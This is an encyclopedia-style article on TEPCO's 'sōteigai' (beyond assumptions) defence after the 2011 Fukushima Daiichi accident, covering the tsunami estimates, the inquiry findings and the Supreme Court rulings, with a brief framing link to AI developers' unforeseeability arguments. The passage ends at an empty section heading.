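# The Fukushima claim of "sōteigai" (beyond assumptions) and the defence that AI failures were unforeseeable

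## The 2011 accident and the claim that the tsunami was "beyond assumptions"

Sōteigai (想定外) is Japanese for "beyond assumptions". The word became notorious after 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant's owner and operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and Japanese officials described the disaster as sōteigai. Much of the public took this to mean that nobody could have foreseen it, and considered that an excuse. A parliamentary commission later called the accident "man-made", yet Japan's highest court cleared both TEPCO's executives and the state. The dispute is a well-documented example of the unforeseeability defence, the argument that someone is not to blame for a failure that nobody could reasonably have predicted. AI developers can make the same argument when their systems fail.

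### The accident

The earthquake struck at 14:46. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), it had a magnitude of 9.0, among the largest ever recorded in Japan, and broke an area of seabed about 500 km long and 200 km wide. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, so pumps must keep moving water through the core. Most of those pumps need electricity, and the earthquake had already cut the outside supply. Shimegi (2012), in *福島原子力発電所の事故における「想定外」について*, a paper on what sōteigai means in reactor safety, reports that all six incoming power lines failed when circuit breakers broke and a pylon fell. The emergency diesel generators then started, as designed.

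The first big wave arrived at 15:27 and the next at 15:35. The ground around units 1 to 4 is about 10 metres above sea level, and the floodwater there reached 14 to 15 metres by the government's figures, or 11.5 to 15.5 metres by TEPCO's. (TEPCO separately estimates the wave itself at about 13 metres near the tide gauge, so published heights vary.) The water swamped the seawater pumps on the shore and flooded the basements that housed most of the diesel generators and switchboards. One air-cooled generator at unit 6 kept working. Units 1 to 3 also lost their battery power, and the backup cooling systems that could run without mains current stopped one after another. Workers tried to inject water with fire engines, but for a time no water reached the cores. The fuel melted, hot metal reacted with steam to make hydrogen, and explosions tore open the reactor buildings. The accident is rated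 level 7, the highest level on the international scale for nuclear events and the same as Chernobyl.

### What the plant had to withstand

No reactor can withstand everything, so each is designed to withstand a set of events called the design basis. These events need not be realistic. Designers assume, for instance, that a main cooling pipe breaks completely, because a plant that can handle that can also handle any smaller leak. Shimegi, following the safety theorist Kazuo Satō, describes the range covered in this way as the designer's responsibility. Engineers argue that accidents outside this range are too improbable to design for. The usual estimate for a severe accident was about one per reactor every 100,000 years.

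For tsunamis, TEPCO changed its number several times:

| Year | Assumed height | Where the figure came from | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Highest level recorded at nearby Onahama port, from the 1960 Chilean earthquake | Wrote it into the licence application |
| 1994 | 3.5 m | Reassessment based on the same Chilean tsunami | Nothing |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | New standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised pumps by 20 cm, with some other work |
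| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Earthquake models of two prefectures | Nothing |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed data | Raised pumps again |

The tsunami height in the licence never changed, so in March 2011 the plant had a formal assumption of 3.1 metres and a working one of 6.1 metres. Both were well below the ground on which the reactors stood, which was 10 metres high. The builders had chosen that height, cutting the site down from 35 metres.

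TEPCO's table also covers the Onagawa plant, farther up the coast, where the assumed tsunami height rose from 2 or 3 metres in 1970 to 13.6 metres in 2002. The 2011 tsunami measured 13.8 metres there. The civil engineers' method could therefore produce a high estimate, but its estimate for Fukushima was low because TEPCO did not assume a great earthquake along the stretch of ocean trench offshore, where there was no historical record of one.

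### Who said it, and about what

The government's Earthquake Research Committee used the word on 11 March, the day of the earthquake. In the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *平成23年（2011年）東北地方太平洋沖地震の評価* (2011), the committee explained that it had assessed the regions off the north-eastern coast one at a time, and wrote that an earthquake in which all of them ruptured together "was sōteigai". The statement was about the earthquake, not the height of the tsunami at any particular place or what a nuclear plant should have been prepared for.

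Kobayashi (2012), in *想定外について*, an article in the civil engineers' magazine, quotes TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, as calling the wave a tsunami that greatly exceeded assumptions. He must have said this in the first weeks after the accident, because the writer Kunio Yanagida had attacked the remark in print by the May issue of a monthly. Shimizu reportedly conceded more in parliament on 18 April 2011, when he told the upper house's budget committee that TEPCO had not been able to anticipate a wave of 14 to 15 metres, and that in this sense its assumptions had to be called lax. The source for that wording is poor, a machine-translated blog post titled *The size of the tsunami can not be assumed Toukyoudenryoku president recognized* (2011). If he did make the concession, it matters because it implies that someone could have made the assumptions stricter.

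*Japan's Rhetoric of Crisis* (Samuels, 2013) collects remarks from other executives who spread the responsibility more widely. Takashi Fujimoto, a TEPCO vice president, asked how far the company could burden its customers with the cost of preparing for disasters that come every several hundred years and exceed what the nation itself had foreseen. Tokio Kanō, a former vice president who had gone into politics, argued that the industry was not solely responsible for the failure of foresight, because that failure came out of democratic debate and government safety standards. Samuels calls this a "masking" argument, which moves responsibility for a failure somewhere else. He also points out that TEPCO had money at stake, since the size of its liability depended on whether the disaster counted as natural or man-made.

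TEPCO made the claim most fully a year later, on 24 April 2012. Its *The scale of the tsunami far exceeded all previously held expectations* (2012) maintained that the earthquake "could not have been foreseen" and that no Japanese organisation in the field could have predicted the wave. That June the company softened its tone but kept to the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese utility admits it failed to plan for tsunami disaster* (2012) reported that TEPCO admitted its managers had been "too optimistic" but insisted that the disasters were "beyond expectations". TEPCO's handout from the same month, *津波対策と津波試算の位置付け等* (2012), rejected the charge that the company had expected such a wave and neglected to act. By then TEPCO had disclosed a 2008 tsunami calculation of 15.7 metres for the site, which it described as hypothetical.

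### Two meanings of one word

In engineering, a sōtei is a target value or boundary condition that a designer adopts because the real conditions are uncertain. Anything worse is sōteigai. The 2011 tsunami was sōteigai in this sense, since the wave was about 13 metres high and the plant was prepared for 6.1, but this excuses nobody, because it means only that the wave exceeded the limit the designers had chosen. In public use the word means something closer to "nobody could have expected this". A Japan Times column of May 2011 noted that both the government and TEPCO kept using a related phrase, *sōtei wo koeru*, which it translated as "beyond what anyone had reason to expect". The column dismissed the phrase as either lying or ignorance, since waves as large had struck that coast before.

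Samuels quotes a TEPCO general manager who said that a tsunami "far beyond the design basis" had caused the accident, and who also called the accident "unforeseeable". The first statement does not imply the second, because a company can leave an event out of its design basis while knowing that it might happen.

On 23 March 2011, twelve days after the earthquake, the presidents of Japan's civil engineering, geotechnical and city planning societies warned in a joint statement that experts must not use the word sōteigai as an excuse (Sakata, Kusakabe and Kishii 2011, *東北関東大震災*). Sakata led the civil engineering society, whose tsunami assessment method TEPCO later cited in its own defence.

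### The case for the claim

The claim has more support than its reputation suggests, especially about the earthquake. Okumura (2011), in *東北地方太平洋岸のプレ−ト境界地震と津波災害*, explained that the official forecast divided the fault into six zones and expected separate earthquakes of magnitude 7.4 to 8.2. Instead, all six broke at once in a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which releases about sixteen times the energy of an 8.2. Two weeks after the disaster, a subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan (2011) acknowledged that earth scientists had not properly examined the possibility of a linked giant earthquake along the trench. Even the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki, who thought that acting on official forecasts could have greatly reduced the tsunami damage, granted in Shimazaki (2012), *３．１１地震から１年*, that nobody had predicted a magnitude 9. But he added that forecasters had predicted tsunami-producing earthquakes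 near the trench in the Long-Term Evaluation of 2002. This limits the argument considerably, because showing that the earthquake was unforeseeable does not establish what TEPCO needed to show, that a wave high enough to flood the plant was unforeseeable.

TEPCO could also say that it had followed the rules. The civil engineers' 2002 method was the standard for every nuclear plant in the country, and the company had reported its results to the government. Several of its staff believed the method was cautious, giving heights that averaged about twice that of the largest tsunami on record. It is fair to ask what more anyone expected of a company that used its profession's method and whose regulator raised no objection.

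Every design must also limit what it protects against. Kobayashi points out that however many scenarios planners write down, something will always lie outside them. Samuels cites an editorial in which the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* asked how anyone prepares for something that happens once in 1,000 years.

I​t is a reasonable question about a sea wall. It is a much weaker one about a reactor, and Shimegi's analysis explains why. Engineers estimate the chance of a severe accident, *P*ₛ, by multiplying the chance of the initial event, *P*, by the chance that the safety equipment then fails, *Q*:

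*P*ₛ = *P* × *Q*

A broken pipe inside the reactor has no effect on the power lines or the diesel generators, so *Q* and the product are both tiny. A tsunami that floods the site both starts the emergency and destroys the power supply, so *Q* is close to 1 and a severe accident is about as likely as the wave. If such a wave comes once in 1,000 years, the plant misses the one-in-100,000 standard by a factor of a hundred. A trial study by TEPCO in 2006 estimated that waves above 10 metres would come only once in 100,000 to a million years, but the company says that it was testing an unfinished method and did not take the result as the real frequency.

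### Kinoshita's five situations

Tomio Kinoshita, a social psychologist at Kyoto University who studied risk, thought that people were using one word for several quite different failures. In Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Assumptions & the Unforeseen* (2012) he separated five situations:

1. Planners leave an event out because it is extremely unlikely. His example is a meteorite hitting a reactor, which the public would forgive as bad luck.
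2. A minority of experts raise the possibility, but most of the profession considers it improbable.
3. Planners know that the event might happen and leave it out in a trade-off, typically against cost.
4. They sense that it might happen and leave it out through overconfidence or pride.
5. Nobody notices the possibility at all, for lack of information or imagination, or because everyone is relying on someone else.

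Kinoshita placed the magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami above 10 metres among the rejected minority views. Some researchers had warned of them, he wrote, but without precise direct observations, and the reliability of documents more than 1,000 years old is hard to judge. He suspected that cost was also a factor. Power companies are unlikely to go beyond what the expert societies recommend, which he called a kind of moral hazard. This somewhat weakens TEPCO's appeal to the standard method, since a standard that protects a company from blame also removes its reason to look further. "Minority" may also be the wrong word for a warning that a government research body had published.

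He judged the total loss of power more harshly and attributed it to overconfidence. Under the commentary to the government's safety guidelines, designers did not need to consider a complete loss of alternating current, because crews were expected to restore the lines or repair the emergency equipment within eight hours. He blamed the government for this more than the power companies. He thought the most sōteigai part of the accident was water reaching the electrical equipment in the basements. The American designer had reportedly put it underground to protect it from tornadoes, and nobody in Japan had reconsidered the layout for a country whose hazards are earthquakes, tsunamis and floods.

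By the time he made these placements, he had changed his mind, or at least become more willing to judge. He wrote a first version of the scheme in April 2011, which is translated in *The Disaster by the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plants and the Risk Science* (Kinoshita, 2021). In that version he accepted the word as legitimate only for cases like the meteorite. He declined to classify the tsunami because he could not verify the facts and expected the matter to end up in court.

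Kinoshita thought journalists wrongly supposed that a design assumption should match reality, and so accused people of incompetence or negligence whenever one turned out wrong. He also criticised government and industry for keeping known risks quiet for fear of a public outcry, and told them to stop hiding behind sōteigai. His most practical point, already in the 2011 version, was that building a plant to survive an unlikely event may be ruinously expensive, but working out on paper what the staff would do if it happened costs little. He wanted planners to do this even for the meteorite, and he applied the same reasoning to warnings that most experts reject.

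## The earlier tsunami estimates and the finding that the disaster was "man-made"

TEPCO received warnings of a large tsunami for more than eight years before the accident. The inquiries of 2011 and 2012 found several of them, but much of what the company's staff and managers said to each other became public only from 2017, through emails and testimony in court cases. The journalist Toshihiro Okuyama reconstructs the history from those records in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in a ten-year review of the accident.

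### 2002: the Long-Term Evaluation

In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published its Long-Term Evaluation of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off the north-eastern coast. Part of it dealt with "tsunami earthquakes", which raise a much larger wave than their shaking would suggest. Historical records gave three in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and none off Fukushima. The headquarters thought 400 years too short a record to rule that stretch out, so it treated the trench as one zone where a magnitude 8-class tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere. Three in 400 years is one every 133 years. If they come at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

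1 − exp(−30/133) ≈ 0.20, or about 20%.

The zone is about 800 km long, and each earthquake would break about 200 km of it. Any one stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, would therefore have an earthquake about every 530 years, and the chance of one within 30 years would be about 6%.

TEPCO kept its 5.7-metre figure, which assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima.

### 2006: what a flood would do

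The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a nuclear plant in Madras, and in 2006 NISA and the power companies set up a study group on flooding. TEPCO's engineers examined what would happen at unit 5 if the sea stood one metre above the ground, but not how likely this was. They found that seawater would pour in through the doors and other openings of the turbine building, and the reactor would lose its power supplies, including the emergency ones. Junichi Matsumoto, a TEPCO manager, told reporters in 2012 that this was "just common sense" to a nuclear engineer.

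From 2006, both the company and its regulator knew that water above ground level would probably cause a meltdown. NISA did not order TEPCO to act on this, but in September of that year new seismic guidelines required plants to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during their working lives, even if only rarely. NISA told the companies to check their existing plants against the guidelines, and TEPCO then had to decide what to do about the Long-Term Evaluation.

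### 2008: 15.7 metres

Tsunami specialists in TEPCO's civil engineering group decided around December 2007 that the check had to include the Long-Term Evaluation. In spring 2008 a subsidiary modelled for them the tsunami that would result if the 1896 earthquake, which had devastated the coast farther north, occurred at the trench off Fukushima. In the model, the water reached about 10 metres at the plant's seawater intakes and up to 15.7 metres where it ran up onto the site.

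The specialists began studying a breakwater and a sea wall. On 23 July they told other nuclear companies that they were arranging for TEPCO to include the Long-Term Evaluation in its design assumptions. Eight days later they met Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, who decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first. TEPCO would keep its existing figure until the society answered.

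Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to estimate a large tsunami anyway, because he knew of no technical grounds for rejecting the headquarters' view. Their superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as a way to gain time.

Senior managers had never accepted the 15.7-metre estimate. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in the specialists' department, told prosecutors that preparing for a tsunami that high had seemed unrealistic to him, and admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the specialists. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later led the emergency response at the plant, told the government's inquiry that academics calling such an earthquake possible was not enough reason to design for it. He also described himself as "almost an amateur"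 on the subject.

When TEPCO later called the 15.7 metres a trial calculation, it understated the figure's importance, since its own specialists were planning a sea wall because of it. Asking a professional society for advice was reasonable. Doing nothing in the meantime is harder to defend, and the referral became a reason for it. When the specialists proposed a joint team with other departments in July 2009, the manager in charge of earthquake-proofing equipment asked how anyone could go to the manufacturers without a definite tsunami height. Sakai had to agree, because it was now up to the society to settle the height.

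TEPCO also had estimates of how often a wave would exceed the 10-metre ground around units 1 to 4:

| Date | Estimated frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | Slightly less than once in 100,000 years |
| May 2006 | Once in tens of thousands of years (trial for unit 5) |
| June 2008 | About once in 70,000 years |
| End of 2010 | Slightly less than once in 10,000 years |

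The May 2006 figure is internal, and it implies that such waves are several times more frequent than the trial study TEPCO published that year estimated. NISA's provisional goal was that a reactor's containment should fail no more than about once in 100,000 years. TEPCO had told the public that containment at these units would fail about once in 100 million years, but its calculation left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

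The specialists showed Muto the 2008 estimate at a meeting on 10 June. *安全目標の観点で抽出する東京電力福島第一原発事故の教訓* (Okuyama, 2026) quotes at length from his testimony about why he set it aside. Muto said that the method was immature, as the people who used it had told him, and that Japan had no official safety goal to compare the result with. He had not paid special attention to the details. His point about the missing goal is a good one, and Okuyama thinks a binding goal might have removed this excuse.

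### 2009: the Jōgan tsunami

Other researchers were studying the layers of sand that tsunamis leave inland. On the plains north of the plant, these layers pointed to huge waves about once every thousand years, the latest in 869, during the Jōgan era. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, asked a panel of NISA's advisers why they had not touched on this at all. He told them "I find it unacceptable," according to *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012).

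TEPCO's own calculation, based on a provisional model of the 869 earthquake, gave a tsunami height of a little under 9 metres at the plant. A tsunami of that height would not have covered the ground at 10 metres, but it would have submerged the seawater pumps at 4 metres, leaving the reactors without their normal way of removing heat. TEPCO referred this question to the civil engineers' society as well.

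### The last weeks

In early 2011 the earthquake headquarters was preparing a second edition of the Long-Term Evaluation, which included the Jōgan research. On 22 February Takao warned Muto by email that NISA might issue instructions once the new edition was published. At a meeting on 3 March, officials of the education ministry, which ran the headquarters' secretariat, showed TEPCO and other companies a draft warning that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima. TEPCO asked them to change the wording, because readers might think that Jōgan-type earthquakes had happened repeatedly. By 8 March the officials had added that there was too little data to tell whether they had.

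TEPCO says it only wanted the text to be accurate. The added sentence may have been fair, but Okuyama objects that a company with so much at stake should not have negotiated a scientific text in private.

On 7 March TEPCO briefed NISA. Kageyama, who obtained the three-page briefing paper through a public records request, reports that it included projections of up to 10 metres. That figure is probably the 2008 result for the wave's height at the shore, before it ran up the site. TEPCO promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, said he had not seen the estimates before the meeting and that he told TEPCO to respond quickly. The meeting lasted 30 or 40 minutes. NISA ordered nothing, as a TEPCO spokeswoman later pointed out, adding that none of the findings had been conclusive.

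Nobody could have protected the plant in the four days that remained. But 31 months had passed since Muto's decision in July 2008.

### Staff and executives

*Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast* (Okuyama, 2024) compares how people at different levels of TEPCO saw the danger in 2008 and 2009. The more senior they were, the less they worried about a tsunami and the less they believed the Long-Term Evaluation. The most junior employee was the most worried. Okuyama attributes this to cognitive dissonance and several biases, including a preference for the status quo and a tendency to avoid subjects outside one's expertise.

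His earlier chapter suggests more ordinary reasons. Reactor engineers, not civil engineers, held the important jobs in the nuclear division. The tsunami group seems to have had only two chances to discuss the risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to senior people in the smoking room. When Takao told engineers in other groups in March 2008 to expect a tsunami of 12 or 13 metres, Sakai warned him to brief the manager earlier next time.

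Most of the testimony dates from after the accident, when executives facing prosecution and engineers had strong reasons to remember being unconcerned and worried, respectively. The emails and meeting papers from 2008 are better evidence, and they support the engineers at least on the main point, that they were preparing to build something and their superiors stopped them.

### Why the Diet commission called it "man-made"

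The Diet commission, known in English as NAIIC, reported in July 2012, before most of this was public. Its chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that natural disasters had triggered the accident but called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

The finding that the disaster was "man-made" was based on what TEPCO and NISA knew and failed to do. Both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level could cut all power at the plant. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not tell it to. TEPCO was due to check the plant against the 2006 guidelines by 2009, but had privately put this off until 2016.

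The commission attributed NISA's failure to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the companies for expertise and information. The commission thought that regulator and regulated had in effect reversed roles. It cited a review in the early 1990s of the rule that designers need not consider a long loss of power, in which regulators asked the power companies to write the justification for keeping the rule. It also cited earthquake risk studies from around 2004, in which 8 of the 27 reactors examined missed the Japanese standard for core damage and nobody published the results.

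The commission also described a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO. The company's managers worked hardest to avoid the risk of lawsuits and shutdowns, and a new safety measure could lead to either by suggesting that the plant had not been safe before.

Kurokawa went further in his foreword to the English edition, calling the accident "Made in Japan" and tracing it to reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, and groupism. He added that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* summed up the report as blaming no single organisation "but rather Japanese culture itself". Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the Financial Times that if culture explains behaviour, nobody has to take responsibility.

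Some in the industry agreed with Kurokawa, including Kitamura (2013), who thought the phrase apt. His paper, *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?*, traced the accident to five decades of habits in the nuclear business, from choreographed disaster drills to a taboo on discussing the design faults of old plants. But the details that came out later favour Curtis. Takao, Kaneto and Okamura had grown up in the same culture and all questioned authority, Okamura in public. Blaming national character is also hard to reconcile with the commission's own findings, which name specific organisations and what they failed to do.

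### What TEPCO could have done

TEPCO changed its position in October 2012, when a reform task force under its new president, Naomi Hirose, conceded that the company could have taken measures beforehand and had held back partly for fear of lawsuits, local opposition and a shutdown. In a fuller plan in March 2013, the company accepted that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power might have prevented the worst of the release. The manager behind the plan, Takafumi Anegawa, had to overcome opposition from colleagues who thought that admitting a human element would betray former executives facing lawsuits. Even so, TEPCO continued to argue in court that its precautions had been appropriate to the science of the time.

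By then Acton and Hibbs (2012) had made the case in engineering terms in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that TEPCO and NISA "might" have predicted a tsunami on this scale if they had followed international practice, and explain that they chose "might" over "would" because hazards are hard to predict. They are more confident that a plant with state-of-the-art protection would have survived the wave. The measures they list were well known: emergency generators and batteries on higher ground or in watertight bunkers, and better protection for the seawater pumps. European operators had strengthened their defences after a storm flooded the French plant at Blayais in 1999, and the Japanese industry knew about it.

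They mistakenly believed that TEPCO's 2008 simulations assumed a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and argued that the company should have followed up the simulations at once because they reproduced a real event. Court records show that the 15.7-metre estimate came from the Long-Term Evaluation, which assumed an earthquake that nobody had ever recorded off Fukushima. This weakens their complaint about prediction but not what they say about protection.

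The Tokai-2 plant, farther down the coast, had done some of this. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres, and the 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there. Workers had not finished sealing the pipe holes in one of the two pump pits, so water got in and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept running. Acton and Hibbs think the plant would almost certainly have lost all three without the work. The company had also waterproofed its buildings between December 2008 and September 2009, for 33 million yen (roughly $350,000).

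Tokai-2 had an easier test, since the wave at Fukushima Daiichi was more than twice as high. Its owner had also raised the pump wall because of an estimate by the local prefecture, whose model gave TEPCO a reassuringly low number. But the comparison does show that small works were cheap and took less than a year.

Some precautions needed no building work. At Tokai-2, someone had to stand by whenever the large cargo doors were open, to close them if a tsunami warning came. Kansai Electric, on the other side of the country, had required its staff to check and close doors during warnings since 1993. TEPCO had no such rule. On 11 March the sea-facing cargo door of unit 1's turbine building was open, with no wall or door between it and the batteries. Okuyama believes that closing it could have considerably reduced the chance of losing battery power at units 1 and 2. This is his opinion, not an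 engineering finding, but closing doors is the sort of cheap planning that Kinoshita recommended even for events that most experts dismiss.

### Contested science and hindsight

The warnings look more uniform in hindsight than they did at the time. The government's inquiry asked seismologists what they had believed before the accident, and reported their answers in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its 2012 final report. Many had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake on this trench because they accepted a theory that such earthquakes occur only where the sinking plate is young and light. Many also assumed that faults repeat their past behaviour. They disagreed about whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. Kunihiko Shimazaki, the best-known supporter of the Long-Term Evaluation, later withdrew part of his argument for it because the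 2011 earthquake did not fit his explanation of how tsunami earthquakes arise.

The Cabinet Office also had the headquarters add a caution about poor data to the preface of the Long-Term Evaluation. In 2006 the government's Central Disaster Management Council left earthquakes with no historical precedent, including one off Fukushima, out of its disaster plans. Judges later disagreed about how much weight the Long-Term Evaluation deserved. The Jōgan research was also unfinished, since its source model took shape only from about 2008 and the size of the wave at Fukushima remained uncertain. In March 2011 TEPCO cited Yuichi Namegaya's work as needing two or three more years. Namegaya told Kageyama that the extent of the risk was still uncertain but the danger was already clear.

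Disagreement of this kind lowers the estimated risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose a planner in 2008 had given the Long-Term Evaluation only a one-in-ten chance of being right. An earthquake expected every 530 years would then count as one expected every 5,300 years. Only some of those earthquakes would flood the site, but international practice is to protect plants against events as rare as one in 10,000 years. TEPCO's specialists made a similar but more careful calculation, in which they surveyed seismologists, tsunami researchers and company engineers and took a weighted average of their conflicting views. The frequencies in the table above therefore already allow for the dispute, so TEPCO could not use it as a further reason to disregard them.

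Hindsight most distorts how we judge the 15.7-metre estimate. Its close match with the 14 to 15 metres of floodwater in 2011 is partly luck, because it was based on a much smaller earthquake than the one that struck. In 2008 it was one of several estimates, and the others were much lower. Hindsight affects our judgement of the 2006 flooding study much less. Its engineers only had to work out what would happen once water rose above ground level, whatever the earthquake or the height of the wave, and nobody at TEPCO or NISA disputed their answer.

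## How the courts divided on foreseeing and preventing the disaster

Residents sued the Japanese state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. Shareholders sued the company's executives, and court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three of them after the public prosecutors declined to. In all these cases the two sides disagreed about whether the Long-Term Evaluation was reliable enough to require action, what that action should have been, and whether it would have stopped the 2011 tsunami. A defendant could win on any of these points, so a ruling that someone was not liable does not necessarily mean that the tsunami was unforeseeable.

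### The Supreme Court clears the state

Japan's industry minister had the power to order a company to repair, alter or shut down a plant that did not meet safety standards, which covered tsunamis. The minister never used this power against TEPCO. To win damages, the residents had to show that this failure to act was markedly unreasonable and that an order would have prevented the harm to them.

Appeal courts had found for the residents. One court held that the minister could have foreseen by the end of 2002 that a wave might rise above the plant's ground level, and should have acted by the end of 2006. It also made it easier for the residents to prove that the disaster could have been prevented. They had named specific precautions, and the judges inferred that these would have worked because the state had not shown otherwise.

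On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court reversed these rulings by three votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the minister should have foreseen the flood. They supposed that he had accepted the Long-Term Evaluation and issued an order, and asked what would have happened next. They even called the 2008 calculation reasonable, as a worst-case estimate with a safety margin. Their argument went as follows:

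1. The normal Japanese defence against tsunamis was to keep water off the site, so TEPCO would have built a sea wall to stop the wave in the 2008 calculation.
2. That wave rose above the ground on the south-eastern side of the site but not along the eastern front, so the wall would mainly have protected the south-east.
3. The real wave came over the eastern front as well. It left up to 5.5 metres of water around the main buildings, where the calculation had given 2.6 metres at most.
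4. The site would therefore probably have flooded despite the wall, and much the same accident could well have followed.

In this ruling, the majority held that foresight would not have prevented the disaster, without holding that nobody could have foreseen it. Lower courts have read the ruling the same way. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court cleared the state in another residents' case "whether or not" the minister could have foreseen a wave above ground level.

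Two justices in the majority added separate opinions. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno conceded that, in hindsight, both TEPCO and the state had been much too slow to examine the Long-Term Evaluation. But he thought the state could have foreseen at most the tsunami described in the Evaluation, and the 2011 earthquake was equivalent to more than twenty of the earthquakes it predicted.

Justice Kōichi Kusano asked what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as predicted. He thought that if the plant would have melted down even then, it might be fair to make the state pay for the damage that the smaller earthquake would have caused. He concluded that the plant would probably have survived, because weaker shaking would have left the outside power supply working. But its survival would have depended partly on luck, because unit 3 was drawing its power through unit 2 that day due to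 building work, and unit 4's fuel was out of the reactor. Kusano wrote that this made him shudder and could be a strong reason for finding that the state had a duty to act.

### Justice Miura's dissent

Justice Mamoru Miura would have held the state liable for all of the residents' losses. He reasoned that the law was meant to prevent a nuclear disaster, however unlikely. So in his view the minister could not wait for scientists to agree, and had to use the latest knowledge and err on the side of safety.

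Miura thought the Long-Term Evaluation met that standard. It came from a body the government had set up to inform disaster planning, and its experts had discussed the objections before reaching their conclusion. The headquarters later rated its confidence in the location and probability of such earthquakes as C, or "somewhat low", but Miura attributed this to the small number of past cases and did not take it to mean that the earthquakes would not happen. He thought one year was long enough to check the science and calculate the wave, so the minister should have seen the danger by July 2003.

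NISA had asked TEPCO for this calculation on 5 August 2002. According to the Tokyo High Court, a TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA settled for an inquiry into how the headquarters had reached its view. TEPCO consulted a member of the headquarters' expert panel who had disagreed with its conclusion, then told NISA that it would deal with the question in its research on probabilities. NISA accepted this. Miura wrote that it was almost as if no regulator had existed.

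He also rejected the majority's view of the sea wall. In the 2008 calculation, the water in front of units 1 to 4 reached 9.3 metres, only 70 centimetres below ground level. Nobody can model a tsunami that precisely, so he thought a responsible designer would have protected the eastern side too.

Even a good wall would have taken years to build, and meanwhile the plant would have been running with its emergency power supply exposed to a known danger. Miura argued that TEPCO would therefore have had to make the rooms containing the emergency power equipment watertight, which was much quicker. He argued that it should also have kept them watertight once the wall was finished, because no tsunami forecast is certain and a single flood could disable all the equipment at once.

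The majority had argued that Japanese plants relied on keeping the site dry. Miura pointed out that no law or guideline set out this approach, and that he could find no reactor licensed on the basis of a sea wall. Companies had built on ground they believed was high enough. Adding a wall to a working plant because the ground had turned out to be too low was unprecedented, so past practice could not show what TEPCO would have done. He accused the majority of judging the case by the thinking of people who had overlooked the danger for years.

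He argued that although the Long-Term Evaluation had not assumed that several zones would rupture together, calling the earthquake sōteigai did not invalidate the assumptions that experts had made. If TEPCO and NISA had acted on those assumptions, he reasoned, they would probably have prevented the accident.

### Watertight doors and higher generators

Miura's argument is also the main one made by the ruling's critics. A sea wall works only if it is high enough and in the right place, so its designers need a good forecast. Sealed doors and vents protect critical rooms from water from any direction, and generators on higher ground may not need sealing at all. Errors in the predicted wave therefore matter much less for these measures than for a wall.

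The difference in depth still matters to some extent, because a door designed for 2.6 metres of water would have had to withstand about twice the pressure at its foot in 5.5 metres, even before allowing for the force of the moving water. Miura relied on safety margins and on the 2008 calculation, which gave a depth of nearly 5 metres beside one building that housed emergency equipment. He added that the tsunami had done no significant damage to the walls and columns of the main buildings, and that even a wall that was too low would have reduced the flood. This is a good case that watertight rooms would have survived, although nobody can test it.

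Kanno objected instead that nobody was proposing such measures at the time. He compared the state to a hospital that, like every other hospital, does not use a particular treatment. He found no sign that any expert before the accident had seriously argued for waterproofing in addition to a wall. Miura answered that outside experts could hardly have discussed what to do about TEPCO's calculation, because TEPCO had not published it.

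Kanno's comparison also makes waterproofing sound more novel than it was. According to the High Court, Chūbu Electric had fitted partly waterproofed doors to its reactor buildings at Hamaoka under permits dating from 1978, 1986 and 1997. In February 2008 TEPCO's earthquake specialists gave senior executives a paper that proposed studying stronger buildings and better seals around doors and pipe openings. The purpose of the Hamaoka doors is unclear, and the TEPCO paper was about a wave of 7.7 metres or more, which might have reached only the seawater pumps. Neither was a plan for a flooded site. But TEPCO did not need to invent waterproofing, and it is hard to believe that its engineers would have overlooked it if the minister had ordered them to deal with a 15.7-metre wave.

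### The 13 trillion yen order

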